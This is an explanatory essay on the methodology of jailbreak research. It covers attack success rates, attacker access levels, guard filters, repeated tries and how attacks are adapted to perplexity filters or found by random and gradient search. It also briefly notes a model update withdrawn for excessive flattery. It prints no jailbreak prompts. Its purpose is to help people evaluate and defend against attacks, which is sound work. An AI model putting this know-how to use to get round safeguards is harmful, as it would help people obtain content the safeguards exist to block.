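# How jailbreak studies specify attacker access, prompt transformations and transfer between models

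## What a jailbreak study measures

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak study takes a set of such requests, alters them in a stated way, sends them to one or more models and counts how often the models comply. Studies usually report the count as a percentage, called the attack success rate, which readers use to rank models or attacks, or to decide whether a safeguard works. The rate depends on choices the researchers make before they send any requests, so two careful studies can report very different rates for the same model.

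### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, including material about crime, weapons and other harmful subjects. This stage, called pretraining, does not teach the model to refuse requests. Refusal comes from later training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like those rated well. Most developers add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the weakness of this method: developers need specific examples of failure to train against, while attackers keep finding new ones. The report cites one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

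*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why models trained to refuse can still be jailbroken. One is competing objectives: developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The other explanation, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining, so a model may understand an unusual input without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues built attacks from each idea and tested some of them by changing the part that was supposed to make them work. In one test, reversing the instructions given to the model removed the attack's effect on every request in the set.

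The trained model is only one layer of a deployed product. OpenAI lists three layers for its GPT-6 Astra: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection of misuse after the fact. A classifier here is a smaller or separate model that sorts text or activity into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic describes a two-stage filter, in which a probe that uses little compute checks the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind that filter, justifies examining both sides by noting that some outputs look harmless until one reads them next to the request.

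The layers matter for measurement because a refusal may come from any of them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) expect systems with such guardrails to resist jailbreaks better than the underlying models alone. OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra's refusals more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, so two testers with different accounts may in effect be testing different targets.

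Refusals have also become harder to recognise. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, that rewards a model for giving whatever help it safely can, including partial answers that nobody could act on. Such an answer is not a refusal, but it is not necessarily a safety failure either.

### Open weights and hosted models

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Some developers publish them, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Others keep the weights private and offer the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers.

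Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that when a model's weights are public, users can switch off any filter outside the model and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer cannot monitor use centrally or recall copies already downloaded. The provider of a hosted model can still monitor its use and withdraw it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found it excessively flattering, but it could not have done so if the weights had already been in circulation.

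A downloaded open-weight model stays the same, so a second team can test exactly the same model a year later. Researchers can also use its internals to construct an attack. A hosted model is closer to what most people use, but the provider may alter it during the experiment. Wei and colleagues tried to limit this problem in 2023 by collecting the data for each model within six days. A high refusal rate under altered prompts is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, since a determined user could retrain the model instead of altering prompts.

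### The parts of a study

Most definitions of a jailbreak share a core idea, which Anthropic describes as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Wei and colleagues give a more exact definition, in which an attacker has a prompt P that asks for restricted behaviour, submits a modified prompt P′ instead, and wants an answer that is still on the topic of P. The last condition matters because if the modification garbles the request so much that the model answers a different question, the attacker gains nothing even though the model has not refused.

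*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation that fits most studies based on prompting. A transformation τ turns the base request P into a new prompt τ(P), and the target model L returns a response, R = L(τ(P)). A judge J then looks at the response together with the base request and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. The target's settings, written φ, are its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), its temperature (how much chance enters into the choice of words) and the maximum length of an answer. Some attacks change these settings and leave the request unchanged.

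A jailbreaking method takes a source model L₀, a set of practice requests and a judge to guide the search, and produces one or more transformations. If L₀ and L are the same model, the study tests a direct attack. If they differ, it tests a transfer attack, which researchers develop on one model and try on another. The study may calculate its reported rate with the same requests and judge used for practice, or it may change either or both.

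Sending requests unchanged, so that τ(P) = P, gives the baseline rate at which the target complies with plain requests. This baseline separates a jailbreak study from an ordinary safety evaluation. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on plain and transformed versions of 264 base requests in eleven categories of harm. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the transformed ones, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. Reporting only the 18.65% would have attributed to the attacks many failures that occur without them. In three of the larger systems, the unsafe rate fell under attack. Maple and colleagues leave open whether these systems were robust, failed to understand the transformed requests, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks.

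### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model with three components to describe what researchers wanted to find out, since a list of parts describes only what they did.

1. Success criteria, written s: a precise statement of which responses count as undesirable for a given request. The criteria are an ideal, such as the verdict an expert would reach in applying a written policy. The judge J is a practical and often faulty stand-in for them.
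2. A distribution of requests, written 𝒟: the whole population of harmful requests that the claim is about. The list of base requests in the experiment stands in for it.
3. Conditions, written C: the constraints, information and resources under which the attacker works, including whether the attack is direct or a transfer.

With these in place the difference between an estimate and the quantity it estimates becomes plain. For one transformed prompt per request and one response to each, the study calculates

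ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ),

the share of its n base requests that the judge marked as successes. The quantity of interest is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)), P) = 1 ], with P drawn from 𝒟,

the probability that a request from the population, attacked under the stated conditions, yields a response that really meets the criteria. Statisticians call α the estimand. Nobody observes it. The attack success rate is evidence about it, and the evidence is good only as far as J resembles s and the list of requests resembles 𝒟.

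The attack success rate α changes with the population of requests, the criteria and the conditions, even when the model's weights stay the same. It is therefore not a fixed property of the model, unlike its number of parameters.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare jailbreak evaluation to a clinical trial. A trial that reports 65% survival on a new treatment and 40% on the old one supports a claim about future patients only if both figures measure the same thing, such as three-year survival. They found a published jailbreak comparison with a similar problem. It reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another on the same Llama 2 model, but the first method had 392 responses per request in which to find a success and the second had one. Both figures may be accurate, but they estimate different quantities, so readers can't infer from the gap which method is stronger.

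A study can define its terms precisely and still measure nothing relevant to safety. The paper gives the example of defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", which a study could measure flawlessly without learning anything about safety. The paper also acknowledges that a team that only wants to show that a weakness exists needs one good example and no rate.

### An invented study, from requests to percentage

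Suppose a team wants to know whether rewording harmful requests weakens a hosted chat model's refusals. The subject of the requests doesn't matter here.

The team writes 100 base requests, ten in each of ten categories of harm, based on the provider's usage policy. The choice of requests affects the result, because models answer mild requests more readily. When Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from an earlier study, they judged that compliance would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not in two. The team sends each of its 100 requests once, in plain form, and the target model answers six. It must then decide whether to keep those six in the test set.

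Next, the team develops the rewordings on a small open-weight model running on its own computers and keeps the five styles that work best there. Because this source model differs from the hosted target model, the study measures transfer. If the team had worked directly on the hosted model, it would have fitted the five styles to that model's weaknesses, and the final rate would probably have been higher. The rate would probably also have been higher if the team had practised on the same 100 requests it reports on.

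The study then sends every request to the target model in all five styles and collects one response to each version, for 500 in all. The settings that matter at this step are the temperature, the system prompt, whether the provider's filters are on, which account sends the requests, and the week in which it sends them.

A second language model, following written instructions, judges the responses. It marks 90 of the 500 as successes, and they fall on 40 of the 100 base requests. The most effective of the five styles succeeded on 24. From one set of data the team could report any of these figures:

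| What the team counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses judged successful | 90 of 500 | 18% |
| Requests on which the best single style succeeded | 24 of 100 | 24% |
| Requests on which at least one style succeeded | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| The same, without the six that the target answered in plain form (all six among the 40) | 34 of 94 | 36% |

Published papers use the name "attack success rate" for several such quantities. The team also picked the best style after seeing the results, so the 24% would probably be somewhat lower on new requests.

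Suppose the team reports a 40% success rate for the attack. Comparing this with the six requests that the target answered without any rewording would be uneven, because the attack had five tries per request and the plain version had one. When the team asks each plain request five times as well, 15 of the 100 get an answer at least once, and the advantage of rewording shrinks from 34 points to 25. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show the effect of repeated tries in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They put 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, and their strictest automated judge found at least one success for half of them, though it had found none when the model answered each request once.

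The choice of judge could change the result more than anything else on the list. In the same paper, one translation-based attack had a success rate of 96.0% when any answer without stock refusal phrases counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model scored the answers for substance.

Chance also affects the result. If the 100 requests were a random sample from the population of requests the team cares about, a result of 40% would have a 95% margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. However, the team wrote its requests by hand, so the margin accounts for sampling error but not for any bias in what the team thought to write.

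### Where the method came from

Jailbreaks circulated on social media from the first release of ChatGPT, mostly as prompts that people had written by hand. Two papers from July 2023 made their study systematic. Wei and colleagues stated what their attacker could see and do, started from requests that the developers' own testers had deemed unsafe, and sorted outcomes into refusal, on-topic answer and unclear. They did not look at a second set of 317 requests until they had collected the data, so they could not tailor attacks to it. They did not assess whether answers were accurate or useful, which later work on judges has tried to do. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched automatically for a single string of text that would work across many requests when added to each. They used open models to find the string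 and then tried it on closed ones, where success ranged from 2.1% on Claude to as much as 84% on OpenAI's models. Studies therefore had to report both the source model, used to find the attack, and the target model, on which it was tested. The models in both papers are long out of date, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many leading models now resist most of the well-known techniques, though new techniques keep appearing.

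### Questions to ask of any study

1. What could the attacker see and change, and would a real attacker have the same access?
2. How many attempts, how much computing and how much human time did the attack take, and did every method in the comparison get the same?
3. What did the transformation do to the request, and did one version serve for all requests or did each get its own?
4. Who or what judged the responses, by which criteria, and does the rate count responses or requests? What was the rate without the transformation?
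5. On which model did the researchers make or select the attack, and how did they choose the models on which they then tried it?
6. How does any claim of transfer compare with what earlier experiments found between models of that kind?
7. Does the report give versions, dates, settings and counts in enough detail for someone else to check the result, and does it explain what it withholds?
8. Does the conclusion concern the requests, models and conditions in the experiment, or does it reach beyond them, and on what grounds?

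## Stating what the attacker can see and control

Someone typing into a chat window can do much less to a model than someone running a downloaded copy of it. A jailbreak study has to specify the attacker's access, because an attack that works with one kind of access may be impossible with another. Researchers usually label this access white-box, gray-box or black-box. Papers define these labels differently, so a reader comparing two studies has to check what each attacker could see and change.

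### White, gray and black boxes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), defines the three labels by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture (the arrangement of its internal layers). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the developer built the model but may be able to send it queries. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know, for example, the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

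In a jailbreak study, access matters mainly because it determines how much the attacker learns from each failed attempt. If the attacker sees only text, a refusal looks the same whether or not the model was close to complying. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. An attacker who sees these probabilities, which services usually report as logarithms, can tell that a change to the prompt made compliance slightly more likely even though the model still refused. An attacker who has the model's weights can also compute gradients, which estimate how small changes to each part of the input would affect the probability of a chosen output.

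NIST lists what an attacker can do separately from what an attacker knows. For generative models, it names four capabilities: control of training data, query access, control of resources the model will read, such as web pages, and control of the model itself. Query access varies between services. Some let the user set the temperature or make particular tokens more likely, and some return token probabilities or several alternative answers.

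An attacker can change a model without being able to inspect it. For example, a provider that sells fine-tuning (further training on examples the customer supplies) lets customers change the model's weights without seeing them. By contrast, the attacker in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) can inspect everything inside the model but can send only a single message, written in reasonably natural text. This attacker cannot remove the system prompt, write the opening of the model's answer, or alter the chat template, which marks where the user's words end and the model's begin.

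### How papers use the labels

Studies differ on whether access to token probabilities counts as black-box, gray-box or white-box. In *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the attacker's black-box access to commercial models includes the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, up to 20 for OpenAI's GPT models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term gray-box for an attack that relies on the same kind of signal. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines white-box access as "partial or full visibility" into the model's internals and counts attacks that use output probabilities as white-box.

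Each choice is defensible, because token probabilities arrive through an ordinary interface but expose part of the model's internal calculation. An attack that depends on them cannot run unchanged against a service that returns only text, so the term "black-box" can mislead readers into thinking the attack would work through any chat window.

Papers also disagree about whether a white-box attacker may retrain the model. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, by Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), the white-box attacker can run the model locally, read its training data, fine-tune it and modify any component. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the white-box attacker the parameters, gradients and architecture but rule out fine-tuning and pre-filling (writing the first words of the model's answer). They want to measure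 jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour, which a model retrained to comply no longer shows.

Black-box attackers differ just as widely. Xu and colleagues let the attacker revise a prompt after each refusal and practise on a surrogate model. The MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues allows only one prompt and one response, with no memory between attempts.

| Threat model | Label | The attacker can see | The attacker can do | Ruled out |
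|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, commercial models | Black-box | Answers and the log probabilities of top tokens | Query through an API | Parameters and gradients |
| Park and colleagues, one of three attacks | Gray-box | Answers and token log probabilities | Use them to guide the attack | Gradients |
| Wu and colleagues | White-box | Some or all of the internals | Search with gradients or output probabilities, or fine-tune | Nothing stated |
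| Wu and colleagues | Black-box | Answers only | Query repeatedly | Internal states |
| Cai and colleagues | White-box | Everything, including training data | Modify any component, fine-tune, run locally | Nothing stated |
| Cai and colleagues | Black-box | Answers only | Alter prompts | Internal mechanisms |
| Xu and colleagues | White-box | Parameters, gradients, architecture | Optimise prompts on the target itself | Training data, fine-tuning, pre-filling |
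| Xu and colleagues | Black-box | Answers, including refusals | Revise prompts, use surrogates | Training data, fine-tuning, pre-filling |
| Maple and colleagues | Black-box | One response | Send one text prompt | Weights, system prompt, filter code, hidden settings, further turns |
| Boreiko and colleagues | White-box | All internals | Send one message within a fluency limit | Pre-filling, removing the system prompt, changing the template |

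The last row shows that the labels "white-box" and "black-box" can be misleading, because they don't establish which attacker is stronger. The white-box attacker of Boreiko and colleagues knows far more than the black-box attacker of Xu and colleagues, but has less freedom over what to send.

The labels "black-box" and "white-box" also describe an attacker's access to a particular model. Cai and colleagues cite the same three attack methods as examples of both black-box and white-box jailbreaking. Both labels can apply because someone can use gradients to build a prompt on an open model and then send the finished prompt to a closed one as ordinary text. A study of that kind has to state the attacker's access to the source model and to the target model separately.

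### Questions that replace the labels

A fuller threat model specifies, for each part of the system, whether the attacker can see it and whether they can change it. Eight parts are enough for most jailbreak studies. The table gives typical answers for the three common ways of accessing a model, but services differ, so researchers should check the one they use.

| Part of the system | Chat app | Developer API | Downloaded weights |
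|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden | Hidden | Visible and changeable |
| Gradients | Unavailable | Unavailable | The user can compute them |
| Token probabilities | Hidden | Some services return the top few | Visible in full |
| System prompt | Hidden; the provider writes it | The developer writes it, though the provider may add instructions | Visible, changeable and removable |
| Conversation history | The user writes only the user's side | The developer can often write both sides | Changeable |
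| Tool definitions | The provider sets them | The developer writes them | Changeable |
| Fine-tuning | Unavailable | Some providers sell it for some models | Available |
| Filters' verdicts | The user guesses from refusals | Some services report them separately | No filter unless the user runs one |

Marking something "hidden" in such a table assumes that the attacker cannot see it, but a patient attacker may find it out. NIST reports that, for certain models, researchers recovered more than 60% of the system prompts in some test sets by sending a small set of fixed queries. Others used a commercial model's API to work out the width of its internal layers and most of the information about one layer. A study may still assume that its attacker does not know the system prompt, but it should not assume that the provider can reliably keep the prompt secret.

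Papers describe filters less often than weights. Maple and colleagues assume the attacker cannot access the implementation of any safety classifier. An attacker without the classifier's code can still learn when it has acted, for instance because the service returns a distinct error or cuts an answer off. This helps the attacker identify which layer stopped the attempt. Some filters also produce a score, and Xu and colleagues include such scores among the signals that attacks can exploit when a system exposes them. A study should therefore report whether its attacker saw a verdict, a score or only the final text.

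Attackers may also control how long a model reasons before it answers, since many recent models let the user choose this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak. Most of its tests used high reasoning settings, a conservative choice because it shows each model near its most resistant. An attacker could choose a lower setting, so a low success rate at a high setting doesn't show that the model is equally resistant at every setting available to customers.

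### What a user without the weights can control

An attacker with no view of the internals may still control much more than one message. Timm and colleagues call everything sent to the model the model input and divide it into five layers:

- The system prompt is text that the model treats as more trustworthy than what the user writes.
- The message history holds earlier turns by the user and the model. An attacker may invent these turns, including answers that the model never gave.
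- The user prompt is the main message and usually carries the harmful request.
- The tools layer holds descriptions of the tools the model can call and the results they return. Models sometimes give this material more authority than they give the user.
- Follow-ups are further messages sent after the model has answered the user prompt.

A person using a chat app normally controls the user prompt and the follow-ups, and can create a history only by conversing with the model. A developer who reaches the same model through an API may be able to write all five layers. Two black-box studies of one model can therefore give their attackers very different powers. Pre-filling, for example, edits the model's side of the conversation, which takes no knowledge of the weights but does require the service to permit it.

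The list describes what an attacker might reach, and a given experiment may use only part of it. Timm and colleagues report that they sent each attack as a single user message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and did not run the models as agents that act over many steps. Their results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who can tamper with a tool's output.

A study that places text in the tools layer should also say whether the attacker is the user or an outsider. NIST classes a jailbreak as a direct attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's main user. If an outsider plants instructions in a web page that the model later reads on behalf of an innocent user, NIST calls it indirect prompt injection. The text that reaches the model might be identical in both cases, but the user wants the harmful answer only in the jailbreak.

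### A bare model and a deployed system

Researchers can test a model by itself or the product built around it. Testing the model alone shows whether it still refuses harmful requests as it was trained to, while testing the deployed product shows whether a harmful answer reaches the user despite the provider's instructions, filters and account controls.

The two answers can be far apart without either being wrong. Cai and colleagues describe the usual arrangement of filters: a guard in front of the model examines the prompt, and another behind it examines the prompt together with the answer. For a harmful answer to get out, the model must comply and the guards must miss it:

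Pr(harmful answer reaches the user) = Pr(model complies) × Pr(guards miss it, given that the model complied).

Suppose a bare model complies with 40 of 100 altered requests, and the guards stop 30 of those 40 exchanges. The attack success rate is 40% for the bare model and 10% for the whole system. If the provider improves the guards so that they stop 38, the system's rate falls to 2%, but the bare model's rate is still 40%.

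The last term is a conditional probability, which a guard's published detection rate usually is not. Cai and colleagues found that one open guard model, looking only at prompts, caught 71.6% of those that an automated attack had produced against a large Llama 3 model. Finding the combined rate requires a test of the whole system. Multiplying the bare model's attack success rate by the remaining 28.4% would be a mistake, because the prompts that get past the model may be easier or harder for the guard to detect than the rest.

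Which figure matters depends on the decision. A developer considering whether to publish a model's weights needs the bare-model result, because users can run the model without the filters. A company running a hosted service needs the system result. It may also want the bare-model result, because a system's low rate could be due entirely to one filter, and an attacker who gets past that filter would meet little resistance. Maple and colleagues designed their benchmark to run on either a bare model or a full system by making no assumptions about what is behind the prompt interface. They expect a system with guardrails to do better still if the model inside it is more resistant.

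Even a bare model runs in some configuration, and an ordinary system prompt can substantially change an attack's success rate. Park and colleagues prepared attacks on seven open models under a default configuration, then varied only the system prompt. The new prompts gave the model one of five personality types and had nothing to do with safety. In 18 of the 21 pairings of a model with an attack, at least one of the five raised the success rate above the default. The largest rise was on a Llama 2 model, from 2% to 58%. Personas could also lower the success rate, and one reduced it from 54% to 2% on a Llama 3.1 model.

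Harmful requests without an attack succeeded 0% of the time in every configuration, so the persona prompts did not simply make the models more willing to answer anything. No persona proved generally safe or unsafe, since the same one could raise the rate for one attack and barely affect it for another. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts of the kind that users share. Their effects ranged from a 10-point decrease to a 50-point increase, relative to a default rate of 14%.

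These were fairly small and mostly old open models, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be in a current commercial product. But it does show that a result from tests with an empty or default system prompt may not carry over to an application whose developer has written a different one. Park and colleagues propose writing the success rate as ASR(m, a, s), where m is the model, a is the attack and s is the state the preceding context has put the model in. Most studies report the success rate for only one such state.

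A system test may not reveal which layer refused, so it gives little guidance on what to repair. The system may also change without notice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues complain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many influential models are closed systems whose providers silently update them and patch them against newly reported attacks. Outside researchers then cannot tell whether a lower success rate in a later test comes from a better model, an added filter, or a patch against one specific prompt.

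### The case for assuming the strongest attacker

NIST gives the main reason for white-box testing: it shows how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary, and it tests whether a proposed defence really works. The argument has a simple mathematical core. Write A for the set of things an attacker can see and do, and α*(A) for the highest success rate that anyone could achieve within those limits. If everything in A₁ is also in A₂, then

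α*(A₁) ≤ α*(A₂).

The stronger attacker can do anything the weaker one can, so a defence that holds against the stronger attacker also holds against the weaker. But a developer who has tested a defence only against people using a chat window doesn't know whether it would hold against someone who has the weights.

Secrecy is also unreliable. System prompts leak, as the extraction results above show, and a developer may publish a model's weights or someone may steal them. When the weights are public, every user has full access. NIST warns that prompts built on open models can also work on closed ones.

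A secret or costly defence may also look better than it is. Rando and colleagues accept that layers of filters protect users, but argue that systems become harder to test rigorously as they become more opaque. They point to other areas of security where keeping researchers away from a system led to serious breaches.

Boreiko and colleagues found a case of this with filters that reject unnatural text. These filters use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. One version uses the target model's own perplexity, and another uses a simple table of word-pair frequencies. An attack adapted to the filter succeeded on 62% of requests against a Llama 2 model with either version, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation when the filter used the target's own perplexity. A study that stopped the attack earlier might have recorded more failures and credited the filter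 with robustness it did not have, which Boreiko and colleagues call security by obscurity.

The weakness in this argument is that experiments measure only the success of the attacks the researchers tried, not α*(A), and for language models the attacks that use the most access are not always the best. Boreiko and colleagues compared five attacks on ten open models. The only one that needed gradients, Zou and colleagues' 2023 method, succeeded on 28% of requests on average. A random search that needed no gradients reached 89%. Rando and colleagues explain that gradients are a poor guide for searching text because it comes in discrete units, and that skilled people often find stronger attacks than automated methods do. The term "white-box" describes what the attacker was allowed to use, so it does not guarantee that the test came close to the worst case.

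### The case for realistic constraints

Most people who misuse a hosted model will do it through the same interface as everyone else. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need no inside knowledge and use interfaces meant for normal use. Of the 34 attack methods that Xu and colleagues catalogue, 28 need only query access to the target, though three of these also use a surrogate model. A study that estimates how often a service will give harmful help should therefore simulate an attacker who can't read the model's weights.

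Constraints on the attacker also let researchers compare attacks and defences. Research on fooling image classifiers settled early on a standard limit, such as changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. Rando and colleagues observe that attacks on language models have no such limit. Attackers may send any text, and lately they may also fine-tune the model or delete parts of it. Letting attackers retrain an image classifier would have made the test pointless, because they could train it to be wrong.

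Boreiko and colleagues offer a limit for language models based on fluency. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The estimated probability that token w follows token v is

P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v),

where C is the number of times the token or pair occurs, with a small correction so that unseen pairs do not get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens is then

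PPL = [ 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇) ]^(1/7),

which is the geometric mean of how surprising each of the seven pairs is. As the window slides along the prompt, its perplexity must stay below a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. Every attack faces the same rule whatever the target model, and a provider could enforce the rule cheaply because it needs only a lookup table.

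The limit stopped nearly all the prompts that the two strongest attacks had produced without regard to it. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted those attacks to the limit, the attacks regained most of their lost success. The random search succeeded 82% of the time with the limit, compared with 89% without it, and the gradient-based attack 24%, compared with 28%. On the smaller of the two Llama 2 models, the random search dropped further, from 82% to 63%. In a smaller test of 50 requests on the same model, a stricter threshold that let through only 95% of ordinary text held the random search to around 25%. Constraints therefore lower measured success, but how much depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about them. NIST includes that knowledge in its definition of white-box access, and a study that uses a filter should always state whether the attacker knew about it.

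A constraint on the attacker is realistic only if somebody would enforce it. A real attacker can type gibberish unless the provider's filter rejects it. Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA recommends a perplexity check for production use, which supports their choice of filter. But when they translated 300 plain harmful requests into other languages, their filter rejected 68.7% of the Finnish versions and 29.0% of the German ones, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. The filter was reacting to the language, so it would probably block many ordinary Finnish messages too. A provider with users in Finland could not deploy it in that form, and a success rate measured under it would not predict how often attacks would succeed there.

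### Matching the attacker to the claim

Rando and colleagues ask researchers to say whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding, and to have it judged accordingly. Showing that people can misuse a live product is useful even if the measure of harm is rough. A paper that aims to explain why models fail needs a narrow, well-defined problem, even an artificial one. This distinction settles much of the dispute, because the two sides often want to support different claims.

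| What the researchers tested | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with full access to its internals | The model has the weakness, and people who hold the weights can exploit it. Whether a hosted product has it remains open. | This is evidence against weaker attackers as well, provided that the search was a strong one. |
| The deployed service, through its normal interface | Someone with that access could misuse the service as it stood on the test dates. | These attacks did not get through. Leaked weights, more permissive interfaces and untried attacks remain open. |

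A study can also combine full visibility with limited control. Boreiko and colleagues let the attacker see everything but send only what a guarded chat service would accept. This suits a provider that wants its filters to hold even if their design becomes public. The resulting attack success rate is a cautious estimate for the service, but it would be too low for an attacker who can download the model and remove the filters.

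The attacker in a study may have different access from the people who can actually reach the model. Maple and colleagues tested open-weight systems, but their threat model assumes an attacker who sends one prompt and sees nothing else. Their figures are informative about users who can only type into a simple application built on one of those models, not about people who can retrain the model.

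## Stating how much effort the attacker may spend

Two attackers with the same access to a model can get very different results if one gives up after the first refusal and the other keeps trying for a week. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. A study that allows ten tries per request records a 100% success rate for both.

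A threat model therefore has to specify the attacker's resources as well as the attacker's access. Five resources affect the result in most studies.

| Resource | What the study should state |
|---|---|
| Attempts per request | How many responses the judge scores for each base request, and whether one success among them is enough |
| Queries to the target | How many messages the target received in all, including those the researchers used to develop the attack |
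| Computing | The work done by the target, by any model that helps write the attack, and by the judge |
| Human expertise | Who designed the attack, how experienced they were and how long they took |
| Adaptation | Whether the attack could change in response to the target's answers or internals |

Counting only one of these can mislead. In the Llama 2 comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, one method had one scored response per request and the other had 392. The first method had already refined its prompt over 500 steps on the same model, which almost certainly took more computing than generating 392 answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even comparison, in which the judge also scores responses to 392 of the 500 intermediate prompts.

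### One try and many tries

If a request succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A study that counts a request as broken after any success reports the average of this quantity over its requests. That average depends on how p varies from request to request, which a single-try rate doesn't reveal. Consider three invented models:

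| Model | Chance of success on each try | Rate with 1 try | Rate with 10 tries | Rate with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| B | 10% for a tenth of the requests, none for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| C | 10% for a fifth of the requests, none for the rest | 2% | 13% | 20% |

Models A and B have the same single-try rate, but a persistent attacker gets answers to about 63% of requests from A and about 10% from B. With B, the attacker soon gets answers to all the vulnerable requests, and further tries on the others fail. Model C looks twice as vulnerable as A in a single-try test but far safer after 100 tries. Single-try and best-of-many rates therefore cannot be compared, and no formula converts one average into the other. If a study publishes the number of successes for each request, readers have most of what they need to calculate both rates.

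Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests, under each of 49 settings, from two Llama 2 models. The single-try success rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 success rate rose with temperature because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one, while the chance fell for many others. Most of the increase in vulnerability that an earlier study had attributed to certain settings came from counting the best of many responses.

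Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as a purpose-built attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for the same model with one try each. The best of that study's 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, they support giving plain requests as many tries as the attack.

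A best-of-many rate also applies only to an attacker who can recognise the successful response. An attacker can test code by running it, but may be unable to tell a correct chemical procedure from a plausible wrong one. In the Llama 2 tests, the success rate fell only modestly when a separate scoring model picked one response for the judge to assess. But the scoring model and the judge were trained on similar data, so a real attacker might choose less well.

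Real attempts are rarely independent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance of success, a person who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179 people, about 26%, succeeded at all. Some people were probably much more skilled than others, some chose easier models, and many may have sent only a few messages. The per-message rate is therefore a poor guide to what any one attacker could do.

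### Static and adaptive attacks

An attacker finishes a static attack before sending it to the target, but changes an adaptive attack in response to the target's answers or internals. Timm and colleagues, who call adaptive attacks "dynamic", distinguish the two by whether the attacker searches against the target. An attack is still static if a language model rewrites the request without receiving the target's answer, or if the attacker sends a scripted follow-up message regardless of that answer.

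A static attack requires only the ability to send a message, while an adaptive attack also requires feedback, which may be only the text of a refusal or may include token probabilities or gradients. An adaptive attacker must also be able to keep trying after repeated failures. If a provider suspends accounts after a run of suspicious requests, this limits the number of queries, and a study without such a limit assumes that the attacker can avoid suspension or has other accounts.

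Researchers can run static attacks in bulk because each needs only one query per request, or a few if it includes follow-ups. An adaptive attack also requires a search. The result may work on many requests, which reduces the search effort per request, but Timm and colleagues judged the search feasible for a handful of prompts and impractical for a test with many attacks and hundreds of requests. They left adaptive attacks for later versions of their benchmark.

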